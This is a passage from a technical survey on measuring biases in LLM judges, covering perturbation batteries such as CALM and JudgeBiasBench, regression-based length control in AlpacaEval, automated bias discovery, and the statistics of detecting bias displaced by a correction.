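The repeat run is necessary because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their output. The table shows part of the results, in percent. The factual pairs come from mathematics and science questions, and the preference pairs come from datasets used for preference training.

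| Judge | Consistency, factual pairs | Verbosity | Sentiment | Consistency, preference pairs | Position | Authority | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0 | 91.5 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.7 | 69.9 | 92.5 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 67.9 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 69.0 |
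| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 95.2 | 66.0 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4 | 88.4 | 65.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 71.0 |

Padding affected GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts more than fake citations did. On the preference pairs, it changed 14.4 percent of its verdicts without any edit and 15.4 percent with fake citations added, a difference of one point. On the factual pairs, it changed 1 percent without any edit and 8.5 percent after padding. Its robustness rates, 84.6 percent for authority and 91.5 percent for verbosity, make it look more vulnerable to fake citations because they don't account for these baseline changes.

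Ye and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT judged two answers about global poverty. After they added an invented web address, ChatGPT switched to the worse answer and praised its World Bank statistics, which had been there from the start. ChatGPT's consistency rate was 90.6 percent, so it would have changed about one verdict in eleven even with nothing added, and one switch proves little. Its robustness rate of 66.2 percent over the whole authority test is much stronger evidence of bias.

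Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate, as Ye and colleagues do, can still miss a strong bias. Suppose a judge picks either of two answers with equal probability, so two runs on the unaltered pair agree 50 percent of the time. If adding a citation to answer B makes the judge pick B every time, the new verdict also matches the original one 50 percent of the time. The difference is zero, although the citation decides every verdict. The share of verdicts won by the edited answer would reveal the bias, because it rises from 50 to 100 percent.

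CALM's rates also don't measure whether a verdict is right. In one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two answers about whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly said no. Claude preferred the one that wrongly placed "laughter" after "litter" (it comes before "lever"), and called its explanation accurate. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer in an angry tone, Claude switched to the other one. The robustness rate records the switch but not the missed error, and if Claude had kept its first verdict, the pair would have counted in its favour.

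### JudgeBiasBench

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier and much smaller set of labelled pairs, EvalBiasBench, in *OffsetBias*. They looked for patterns in the mistakes of six judges, tested each suspected bias on further examples, and kept those that affected most of the judges. The set has 80 hand-made pairs covering six types of bias: length, concreteness, familiar knowledge, answers that continue a text instead of following the instruction, answers that obey an instruction quoted inside the text, and answers that summarise or discuss a text the user forgot to attach. A judge sees each pair in only one version, so the set measures accuracy and not the effect of an edit. Each type has about 13 pairs, so a single verdict moves its score by seven or eight percentage points.

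JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, has 4,504 pairs and covers 12 types of bias in four groups:

- Superficial quality covers length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness.
- Context covers bandwagon remarks and "superficial reflection", in which the phrase "wait, wait, wait" between the two answers makes the second look like a considered revision.
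- Presentation covers the order of the answers.
- Diversity covers gender and race.

For each type, the team sampled 500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which humans marked the better answer. Except in the length test, they kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. Park and colleagues had set a similar limit after finding that a judge's accuracy fell beyond that ratio.

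For the seven superficial features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, the team put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the edited answers, and the team dropped every pair on which the model disagreed with the human label. The bandwagon, reflection and position tests left the answers unchanged, so they needed no filter.

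The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

BSR = verdicts right before the edit and wrong after it / verdicts right before the edit.

Counting only verdicts that were right before the edits keeps old mistakes out of the numerator. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, was wrong on 2,582 of the 4,504 pairs after the edits, but only 763 of those mistakes were new. Its low accuracy comes mainly from judgement error, which an overall error rate would have mixed with bias.

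High accuracy on the original pairs doesn't guarantee a low BSR. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were right on 83.0 and 83.1 percent of those pairs, but their BSRs were 11.4 and 23.3 percent.

A judge's BSR also depends on the test. Lengthening the worse answer changed 10 percent of ChatGPT's verdicts in CALM, while the length edits in JudgeBiasBench overturned 66 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts. ChatGPT in CALM was a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so model differences probably explain little of the gap. CALM used factual pairs with a clear difference in quality, which makes it harder for a preference for length to change the verdict. JudgeBiasBench used ordinary preference pairs and also shortened the better answer. A team can therefore compare rates before and after a correction only if the pairs and edits stay the same.

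### Reading the flip counts

BSR leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right, which Zhou and colleagues report separately. These verdicts lead to quite different interpretations of judges with moderate BSRs. The table compares two prompted judges with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was run only on the nine tests that apply to single answers.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork reward model |
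|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,504 | 4,504 | 3,004 |
| Right before the edit | 3,112 | 3,777 | 2,494 |
| Right to wrong | 1,087 | 384 | 288 |
| Wrong to right | 118 | 291 | 243 |
| Right after the edit | 2,143 | 3,684 | 2,449 |
| BSR from the counts | 34.9% | 10.2% | 11.5% |
| BSR as reported | 35.2% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Net loss of accuracy | 21.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |

The two BSR rows differ slightly because they weight the bias types differently. Dividing the totals gives more weight to types on which the judge had more right verdicts, while the published figure weights each type by its number of pairs. Weighting GPT-3.5-Turbo's 12 rates by number of pairs does give 35.2 percent.

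GPT-3.5-Turbo's result is easy to interpret because the edits consistently pulled it toward the worse answer. More than nine of its judgments changed from right to wrong for every one that changed from wrong to right. Claude's changes were more mixed. Its BSR is a little under a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but its net loss of accuracy is only a tenth as large. Claude no longer made 291 of its 727 original mistakes after the edits, even though they were meant to make the worse answer more attractive.

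One possible reason is noise. When a judge sees the same pairs twice, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right are equally common on average. The gap between 384 and 291 is too large for noise alone. The significance test that Zhou and colleagues used gives (93 − 1)² / 675 = 12.5, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.001. But noise could still account for most of the changes in each direction.

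Two other results make noise a less likely explanation. If noise explained all 291 improvements, it should also have overturned about 291 of Claude's 3,777 right verdicts, or 7.7 percent. At that rate, about 22 of the 287 right verdicts on the concreteness pairs should have changed, but only about 5 did. The reward model provides stronger evidence because it has almost no noise. It gives the same answer the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, yet 243 of its 510 mistakes disappeared, so something about the edited pairs must have caused the change.

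The judges may penalise some of the added features. Claude might, for instance, give higher scores for attractive formatting but lower scores for flattery, and a total over 12 bias types would then combine changes in both directions. The rewriting may also have damaged the worse answer, for example by making it clumsy or exaggerating its errors.

The filter is another plausible cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the pairs only after the edit, so a pair was more likely to survive if the edit had made the better answer's advantage clearer. The surviving pairs may be easier to judge in their edited version than in the original, and any strong judge would then get some pairs right that it had got wrong before the edit. This would partly hide the effect of a real bias. Running the filter on both versions and keeping only the pairs where Gemini agrees with the human label both times would reduce the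 problem.

### Repeat runs and mirrored edits

Two further runs could separate most of these explanations. The first shows the judge the unaltered pairs again, as in CALM. The second adds the feature to the better answer instead. The table shows the pattern to expect if each cause acts alone.

| Cause | Unaltered pairs again | Feature added to the worse answer | Feature added to the better answer |
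|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Equal numbers in both directions | Same as the repeat run | Same as the repeat run |
| Judge favours the feature | Few changes | Mostly right to wrong | Mostly wrong to right |
| Judge penalises the feature | Few changes | Mostly wrong to right | Mostly right to wrong |
| Rewriting damages the edited answer | Few changes | Mostly wrong to right | Mostly right to wrong |

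If a repeat run with Claude changed about 290 verdicts in each direction, noise would explain nearly all the improvements, and the edits would have turned roughly 90 right verdicts wrong. If the repeat run changed only 30 in each direction, the edits would explain most of the changes both ways, and mirrored edits for each bias type would show which features Claude favours and which it penalises.

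The mirrored run is also needed to detect overcorrection. JudgeBiasBench puts each superficial feature on the worse answer, so a judge that has learned to reject every answer with a citation gets a BSR near zero, the best possible score, on the authority test despite this new bias. One-sided adversarial sets have the same problem. The identity tests do the reverse and always put the cue on the better answer, so a judge that favours answers by women would look unbiased.

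CALM runs two of its tests both ways, applying the change to the better answer or to the worse one. In the first, which adds an irrelevant remark, GPT-4o kept 74.9 percent of its verdicts when the remark concerned the better answer and 83.0 percent when it concerned the worse one. Placement matters far more in the sentiment test. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the worse answer to sound angry, GPT-4o kept 98.7 percent of its verdicts, but when the better answer was made angry, it kept only 24.3 percent. The consistency rate on these pairs was 99.8 percent, so noise can't explain the drop. GPT-4o's overall sentiment score of 69.9 percent hides this difference because it averages over four emotions and both placements. Across the four emotions, GPT-4o kept 98.2 percent of its verdicts when the emotion was in the worse answer and 41.7 percent when it was in the better one.

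Even so, the mirrored sentiment test can't show whether GPT-4o penalises anger as such or the rewriting made the answer worse, because the last two rows of the table predict the same pattern. As a partial comparison, GPT-4o kept 72.7 percent of its verdicts when the better answer was made cheerful, so rewriting an answer in an emotional tone doesn't always do as much harm as making it angry. It's also debatable whether penalising anger should count as bias. The angry answer about the dictionary ended by ordering the user to "Get it right!", and many users would reasonably prefer a politer answer.

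### What else changes with the edit

To tell whether a judge is penalizing a feature or the edit has damaged the answer, an experiment also needs an edit that rewrites the answer without adding the feature. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes this kind of baseline for experiments on language models generally, comparing the effect of the edit under study with the effect of paraphrases that change a similar amount of text. In one set of experiments, on factors such as a patient's gender, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant after this comparison. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The method did detect a clear gender bias when models classified people's occupations from their biographies, so the baseline doesn't erase every effect.

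A paraphrase baseline would help with the identity tests in JudgeBiasBench. "I am a woman" is an irrelevant way to begin an answer about decimals, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's BSR of 10.3 percent for gender could partly reflect a penalty for irrelevant openings. Replacing the identity statement with a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

*RATE* (2024) uses reward models to check rewriting in another way. A language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and then rewrites it again to change the attribute back. If the rewriting affected nothing else, the rewards after the second rewrite should have the same distribution as the original rewards. The distributions differed, so the rewriting had also changed other attributes that affect the reward. An experimenter can reduce this problem by comparing the once-rewritten answer with the twice-rewritten one,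 because both have been through the language model and any unintended changes they share cancel out.

Adding a citation also makes an answer longer. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a worked calculation grows from 29 words to 35 when GPT-4-Turbo adds an invented textbook, even though the edited version loses its closing sentence, "So the answer is 11." A judge biased only toward longer answers could switch to this version and appear to have an authority bias. If a team then removed the length bias, the authority score would improve too, and the team might conclude that its correction works on several biases. To separate the two effects, the team could add a neutral sentence of the same length as the citation to a second copy of the answer.

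An edit can also hide a bias if it adds two features with opposite effects. In CALM's example of padding, the longer version of a calculation is full of phrases like "ya know?" and "So yeah". A judge that favors length but penalizes slang might give the same verdict as before and look unbiased.

Human reviewers catch some of these problems. Five annotators found an unintended bias in about 7 percent of CALM's lengthened answers. GPT-4o changed only 2.3 percent of its verdicts on the verbosity test, so even a few flawed edits could account for much of its result. The published check covers the verbosity, sentiment and fallacy edits, but not the fake citations.

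For JudgeBiasBench, two annotators examined 100 rewritten pairs that had passed the filter and judged that the better answer was still better in 97. The failure rate was highest for beauty, at 2 of 16 pairs, and Claude also had its highest BSR on beauty, 22.1 percent. Some of those changed verdicts may therefore be correct because the edit really had improved the worse answer, though 16 pairs are too few to estimate how many. Zhou and colleagues give an example from a pair they rejected when verifying their training data. The user had written "I want to argue with you", and an edit meant only to improve the formatting turned the worse reply into a useful guide to debating.

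Language models do most of the writing and checking in both batteries, so the writer and checker may miss the same problems. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the factual answers, edited them and then served as one of the judges. In JudgeBiasBench, one Gemini model checks another's work, but only for which answer is better. An edit can therefore add an error to the better answer and still pass if that answer remains slightly better.

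The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also share the biases under test. It rejected 203 of the 500 pairs in the race test (41 percent), although a single sentence before an answer hardly changes its substance. Some disagreement with the human labels is normal, but the strongest judges disagreed with only about a quarter of the labels on the unedited, unfiltered bandwagon pairs. If the identity sentence sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer the other answer, the filter removed the pairs on which a strong judge shows the bias.

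### Running the whole battery before and after a correction

A battery of perturbation tests can reveal displacement because it measures the target bias and many others on the same pairs. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with the score Q + 0.5L + 0.1F, compares pairs in which the better answer's lead in quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two answers start with equal length and formatting. Each edit adds one unit of one feature. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each edit overturns.

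| Judge | Length on worse answer | Length on better answer | Formatting on worse answer | Formatting on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (a) Retrained without length | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| (b) Subtract 0.56L | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| (c) Subtract 0.5L | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

All three corrections look perfect in the first column, the only one a narrow test of length bias would include. In (a), the formatting rate rises from 10 to 40 percent, which shows that the bias was displaced onto formatting. In (b), the mirrored length test shows a slight overcorrection. In (c), the formatting rate stays at 10 percent, so the correction left that bias unchanged. Unlike raw slopes, these rates separate the three cases, because the edits change length and formatting separately.

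Impure edits can hide displacement. Suppose the model that adds formatting also makes the answer longer, by 0.6 units of length for each unit of formatting. The formatting test then overturns 40 percent of the original judge's verdicts, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The rate is also 40 percent under (a), so the test misses the displacement. Under (c), the rate falls from 40 to 10 percent, and the team would wrongly believe that it had reduced the formatting bias. Pure edits therefore matter even more for detecting displacement than for measuring a single bias.

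A change in BSR can also mislead because the correction changes which verdicts are right before the edit. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs and an edit overturns 160 of those verdicts, a BSR of 20 percent. After a correction, the judge is right on only 700 pairs, all among the original 800, and the edit overturns 70, so the BSR halves to 10 percent. But if 80 of the 160 overturned verdicts were on the 100 pairs that the judge now gets wrong even without the edit, the edit had originally overturned only 80 of the other 700. On the pairs that the judge got right both before and after the correction, the BSR fell only from 11.4 to 10 percent. A team should report this comparison alongside the two BSRs.

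Both judges also need a repeat run on the unaltered pairs, each in the same order as before. This could help explain results like Gemma 4's drop on the position test after the external detector's feedback. Instability would also lower agreement between the repeated runs, while a position bias would produce more wins for one position.

A battery of tests misses bias that moves to a feature it doesn't cover. Even for a common feature, detection can depend on which battery a team chooses. CALM, for example, has no test for formatting. A team that used it on correction (a) would see the verbosity bias disappear but would not measure the formatting bias that replaced it.

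## Detecting a new bias in the verdicts: regression, feature discovery and sample size

Unedited answer pairs differ in many ways at once, so a judge's verdicts on them contain information about many surface features, including ones that no test battery covers. But length, formatting and quality vary together in these pairs, so the analyst has to separate their effects with statistics instead of by editing the answers.

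### Fitting the same regression twice

The usual tool is logistic regression. For a pair of answers A and B, let ΔQ be the difference in quality and Δf₁ to Δfₖ the differences in a panel of k surface features, such as length, formatting and number of citations. The model is

P(A beats B) = σ(α + β_Q ΔQ + β₁Δf₁ + … + βₖΔfₖ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If A is always the answer shown first, α measures position bias. If the length coefficient is 1 and length is in standard deviations, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 73 percent of the time.

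To check a correction, the team collects verdicts from the old and new judges on the same pairs, fits the model to each set and compares the coefficients. The table shows this comparison for the judge from the earlier example, which scores answers by Q + 0.5L + 0.1F, with some randomness added to its verdicts.

| Judge | Quality | Length | Formatting | Length ÷ quality | Formatting ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
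| Before correction | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Length bias removed | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Length bias displaced onto formatting | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Same biases, more random verdicts | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the length and quality coefficients have both halved, because randomness shrinks every coefficient in a logistic model. One unit of length still offsets half a unit of quality in the judge's verdicts. A before-and-after comparison should therefore also report each coefficient divided by the quality coefficient, since the length coefficient alone would suggest that the debiasing had partly worked.

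The team also needs to know whether a change in a coefficient is larger than chance would produce. It can fit one regression to both judges' verdicts and give each feature an extra term that applies only to the corrected judge. The coefficient of each extra term is the change in that feature's coefficient, and its standard error has to account for both judges having seen the same pairs.

### Quality has to be in the model, and measured well

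If better answers also tend to be longer, a regression without a quality term attributes the effect of quality to length. Researchers have used various substitutes for a direct measure of quality. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed over 12,000 human votes on language models that search the web. It used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths, and added differences in features such as response length and number of citations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared human-rated answers while holding constant the prompt, the answer's position and the model that wrote it. Length still had the strongest association with the ratings.

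The identity of the model is a crude measure of an answer's quality, because a good model sometimes writes a bad answer. This random error makes the result less precise and also creates false length bias. Suppose a judge scores purely on quality, quality and length correlate at 0.4, and half the variance in the team's quality measure is error. A linear regression of the judge's score on measured quality and length then gives quality a weight of 0.46 and length a weight of 0.22. Without the quality term, length would get a weight of 0.40, so including the noisy measure removes a little under half of the false bias.

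This error cancels in a before-and-after comparison only if the judge's response to quality stays the same. If a correction makes the judge respond 1.5 times as strongly to quality, the false length weight rises from 0.22 to 0.33, and the team sees a growing length bias in a judge that has none. The ratio of the length weight to the quality weight is 0.48 in both cases, which is wrong as a measure of bias but correctly shows no change.

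A biased quality measure is more dangerous. If the team takes its quality scores from another LLM judge that favors long answers as strongly as the judge being tested, the quality term already contains the length bias, and the length coefficient can be zero even if the tested judge is strongly biased. Pairs with checkable answers, like those in JudgeBench, avoid this problem, but they measure only correctness.

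### Features that rarely come apart

When two features are strongly correlated, few pairs show which one the judge responds to. With 400 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the length coefficient is about ±0.22 if length is unrelated to every other feature. (This assumes that p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning, averages 0.2.) The interval widens to ±0.27 if length and formatting correlate at 0.6, and to ±0.50 if they correlate at 0.9.

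This instability can look like displacement. The errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated, so a sample that gives too low a length coefficient will usually give too high a formatting coefficient. A team that fits the model before and after a correction could see the length coefficient fall and the formatting coefficient rise by chance alone. The sum of the two coefficients is much more reliable than either one. To estimate them separately, the team needs pairs in which length and formatting don't increase together, such as a long plain answer and a short formatted one.

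A regression can reveal little about features that barely vary in the dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures a fixed list of traits in preference data, found that greater use of bold and italics was relevant to 60 percent of comparisons in general data from a public chatbot arena but only 2 percent in PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics. A judge could therefore develop a strong bias toward bold text, and its verdicts on PRISM would hardly change.

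### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known regression of this kind corrects the leaderboard of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. A model's score is its win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring its answer. The judge favoured long answers so strongly that the baseline model's own win rate rose from 22.9 percent when prompted to be concise to 64.3 percent when prompted to be detailed.

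Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, they fit

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / sd(ΔL)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where φ is estimated separately for each model and the tanh function makes further length count for less and less. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect models differently. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term deleted:

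corrected win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

For example, if a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.5 and φ = 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds tanh(1) = 0.76. Ignoring the instruction term, the model's chance of winning is σ(0.26), or 56 percent. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.5), or 38 percent.

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the concise and detailed prompts. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This rise in correlation is somewhat uncertain, since it is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

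Differences in quality can distort this regression too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short answers now always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ, which attributes less of the result to length and more to the model's general strength, reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2 percent.

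Some sensitivity to length remains in ordinary use. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23 to 29 percent by changing only the target length in its instructions. This could be residual length bias, but the longer answers may also have been more useful.

The larger limitation is that the formula adjusts only for length. A model that puts headings and bullet points in nearly every answer has an almost constant formatting advantage, and the regression adds it to θ_m, which the correction keeps. For example, two models might write the same content at the same length, one in markdown and one in plain prose. *Judging the Judges* measured a style bias of +0.72 on such pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so markdown would win about 86 percent of the time if there were no ties. The length-corrected win rate would also be 86 percent,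 when it should be 50. In a small check, two people chose the markdown version in 57 percent of cases. Dubois and colleagues point out that extra features for other biases could be added to the regression, but this only covers biases that someone has already thought of.

### Searching for features nobody listed

Two kinds of method search for features without a predefined list. One identifies how answers differ and then tests which differences predict the verdicts. The other uses a language model to explain a judge's mistakes.

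Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied the first approach to seven preference datasets, most of them labelled by people. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one list from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each difference from a few active features. The autoencoder learned 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a given pair. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs on which it was strongly active and described what distinguished the answers. To check the description, they had a smaller model use it to label 300 other pairs, and they kept the feature only if those labels correlated significantly with its actual values. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression of the preferences on each feature, controlling for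 the difference in word count.

The features capture much, but not all, of what drives preferences. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they predicted the preferred answer with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In one dataset where annotators explained their choices, 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features picked at random. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which prompts a language model to infer the principles behind a set of preferences.

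Users of one public arena unexpectedly disliked refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, even though many of the refused requests were harmful. In another dataset, emphasising sustainability also unexpectedly lowered the win rate, by 34 points. Three quarters of those annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The feature was a marker of lower quality, but the regression couldn't show this because it has no quality term. It also tests features one at a time, controlling only for length, so it doesn't separate the effects of other features that occur together.

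*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find unsuspected biases in LLM judges' verdicts. The approach would suit a before-and-after test. The features and their descriptions come from the answers, not the verdicts, so a team could build the list once and regress both the original and the debiased judge's verdicts on it. A displaced bias would appear as a feature whose coefficient had grown after debiasing. To avoid selecting features because of chance patterns, the team should choose suspect features on half the pairs and test them on the other half.

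BiasScope takes the second approach. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, start with seven known biases and a "teacher", usually the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The search then runs for up to four rounds:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, so that it contains one of the known biases.
2. The judge under study compares the answers and explains its choices. Where it is wrong, it has to explain its faulty reasoning further.
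3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees in them and merges duplicates.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher adds that bias to the worse answers in 620 JudgeBench pairs. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list.

The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small and medium-sized judges. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number fell from 48 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest. Adding the biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 points.

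The acceptance rule in step 4 is too loose. It accepts any rise in the error rate, so an edit with no effect has nearly an even chance of passing. For the judge Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" was accepted because the error rate rose from 36.7 to 37.1 percent, a difference of two or three pairs. The rate on the unedited pairs varied as much between rounds, from 36.6 to 37.1. Most of the list has stronger support, since 12 of this judge's 14 biases raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points. But the list includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", along with elaboration, explanation and information bias. These may all be one preference for fuller answers.

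Length could explain much of that preference. In a separate check on RewardBench, the edits raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent. The rate fell to 27.9 percent when Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to about their original length. For a Mistral judge, the three figures were 34.7, 54.7 and 36.1 percent. Cutting the answers therefore removed about nine tenths of the increase, though Lai and colleagues emphasise that the error rate stayed above its starting point and conclude that length is not the main cause. The cuts also removed some of the biased content, so we can't tell from this check how much of the effect was due to length.

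No published study appears to have run either kind of search on the same judge before and after debiasing. Lai and colleagues came close when they used the biases they had discovered to create training pairs and retrained two judges. They reported that the overall error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3 to 13.3 percent for one judge and from 21.5 to 20.3 percent for the other. They did not report a second search, which could have shown whether new biases had replaced the old ones.

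If a team runs BiasScope before and after debiasing a judge, it should combine the two lists of biases and test both versions of the judge on every bias. It shouldn't compare the number of biases found, because that number depends heavily on the search. One round found 12 biases in the Mistral judge with a quarter of the RM-Bench data and 27 with all of it. BiasScope only edits the worse answer, so the tests should also include mirrored edits to the better answer.

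### How precise a bias score is

Many published bias scores come from small samples. *Judging the Judges* uses 50 pairs per bias and a signed score b, the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share for the other answer. If there are no ties, its standard error is

√((1 − b²) / n).

For b = 0.7 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.51/50) = 0.10, so the 95 percent interval is about ±0.20, which is narrow enough to show that the judge has a strong bias. Near zero the interval widens to ±0.28. Even if a correction brings the measured score to exactly zero, the judge could still prefer the feature in anywhere from 36 to 64 percent of pairs.

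A change in a score is harder to measure than the score itself. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o's length score went from −0.04 to +0.26 when it had to reason step by step before its verdict. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples of 50, the change is 0.30 ± 0.39, an interval that includes zero.

But both scores come from the same 50 pairs, which allows a paired test. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose verdict changed and checks whether the changes went mostly in one direction. With no ties, a change of about 0.3 means that about eight more verdicts moved towards the longer answer than away from it. If ten moved towards it and two away, an exact version of the test gives p = 0.04, but if 14 moved towards it and six away, the same net shift gives p = 0.12. The two average scores can be identical in both cases, so a paper should report the number of changes in each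 direction.

Testing both versions of a judge on the same pairs of answers can greatly narrow the confidence interval for the difference between them. On 400 pairs with human labels, swapping the order of the answers corrected 31 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 4.75 points in accuracy. The paired interval around that gain is ±3.2 points, which excludes zero. If the two versions had judged different sets of 400 pairs, the interval would have been ±6.6 points, too wide to rule out noise.

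### Many biases, many tests

Searching for displaced bias involves many tests, and each can give a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues report 12 bias types for each judge. If a correction changes nothing and a team runs 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. A team that tests every bias type and reports the most striking change will therefore often report displacement that did not happen.

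The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12 = 0.0042 here. The Holm-Bonferroni method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

When a study runs many tests, borderline results depend on details of the analysis. *Judging the Judges* compares debiasing strategies with a plain prompt 20 times, and reports in some places that three differences remain significant after the Holm-Bonferroni correction and in others that only two do. The third is for Claude Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning, and needs a p-value of at most 0.05/18 = 0.0028. The p-value is 0.0009 in the paper's regression but 0.004 in McNemar's test, so the result is significant only in the regression.

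Stricter thresholds also make a real displaced bias easier to miss, which may be the more serious mistake in an audit of a correction. A team can reduce both false alarms and misses by first screening all the features at the ordinary 5 percent level, then testing only the flagged features on fresh pairs, with a threshold adjusted for how many were flagged.

### Showing that a bias did not grow

A finding of "no significant change" in an off-target bias is weak evidence that the bias stayed the same, because a test with too few samples can miss a real change. *Judging the Judges* estimates that its 400 pairs can reliably detect accuracy changes of about four to five points, and warns readers not to treat smaller, non-significant differences as zero.

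Its results for GPT-4o show that a judge's behavior can change a lot while its accuracy hardly moves. The strongest combined strategy, which uses reasoning, a scoring rubric and order swapping, corrected 42 of GPT-4o's 400 verdicts and spoiled 39 (p = 0.82). The difference is not significant, but about a fifth of the verdicts went from right to wrong or the reverse.

In an equivalence test, the team has to show that a bias is practically unchanged, rather than assume so until the data show a change. Before collecting data, the team sets a margin, the largest change it will tolerate. The bias counts as practically unchanged only if the whole 90 percent interval for the change lies within that margin. (The level is 90 percent because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5 percent, one for each end of the margin.) For GPT-4o's accuracy, the change is +0.75 points, with an interval from about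 −3.0 to +4.5. The accuracy counts as unchanged with a margin of five points, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of three. The margin has to be set in advance because a team that has seen the interval can always choose one wide enough to pass.

These tests need more pairs than most bias sets contain. Suppose a correction changes 20 percent of the verdicts on an off-target test, equally often in each direction, and the margin is five points. With 50 pairs, the 90 percent interval is about ±10 points, so the judge cannot pass even if the measured change is zero. With about 690 pairs, the judge has an 80 percent chance of passing. If the correction changes only 5 percent of verdicts, about 170 pairs are enough.

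The required sample size grows when the team wants to check a correction against a whole battery of biases. With one target bias and 11 off-target ones, a harmless correction would have to pass 11 tests. If the tests are independent and it has an 80 percent chance of passing each, it will pass all 11 only 9 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent requires a 98 percent chance on each test, which takes about 1,260 pairs per bias, or nearly 14,000 in total. JudgeBiasBench, one of the larger batteries, has about 375 pairs per bias.

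## Before-and-after tests of prompts, order swaps and bias detectors

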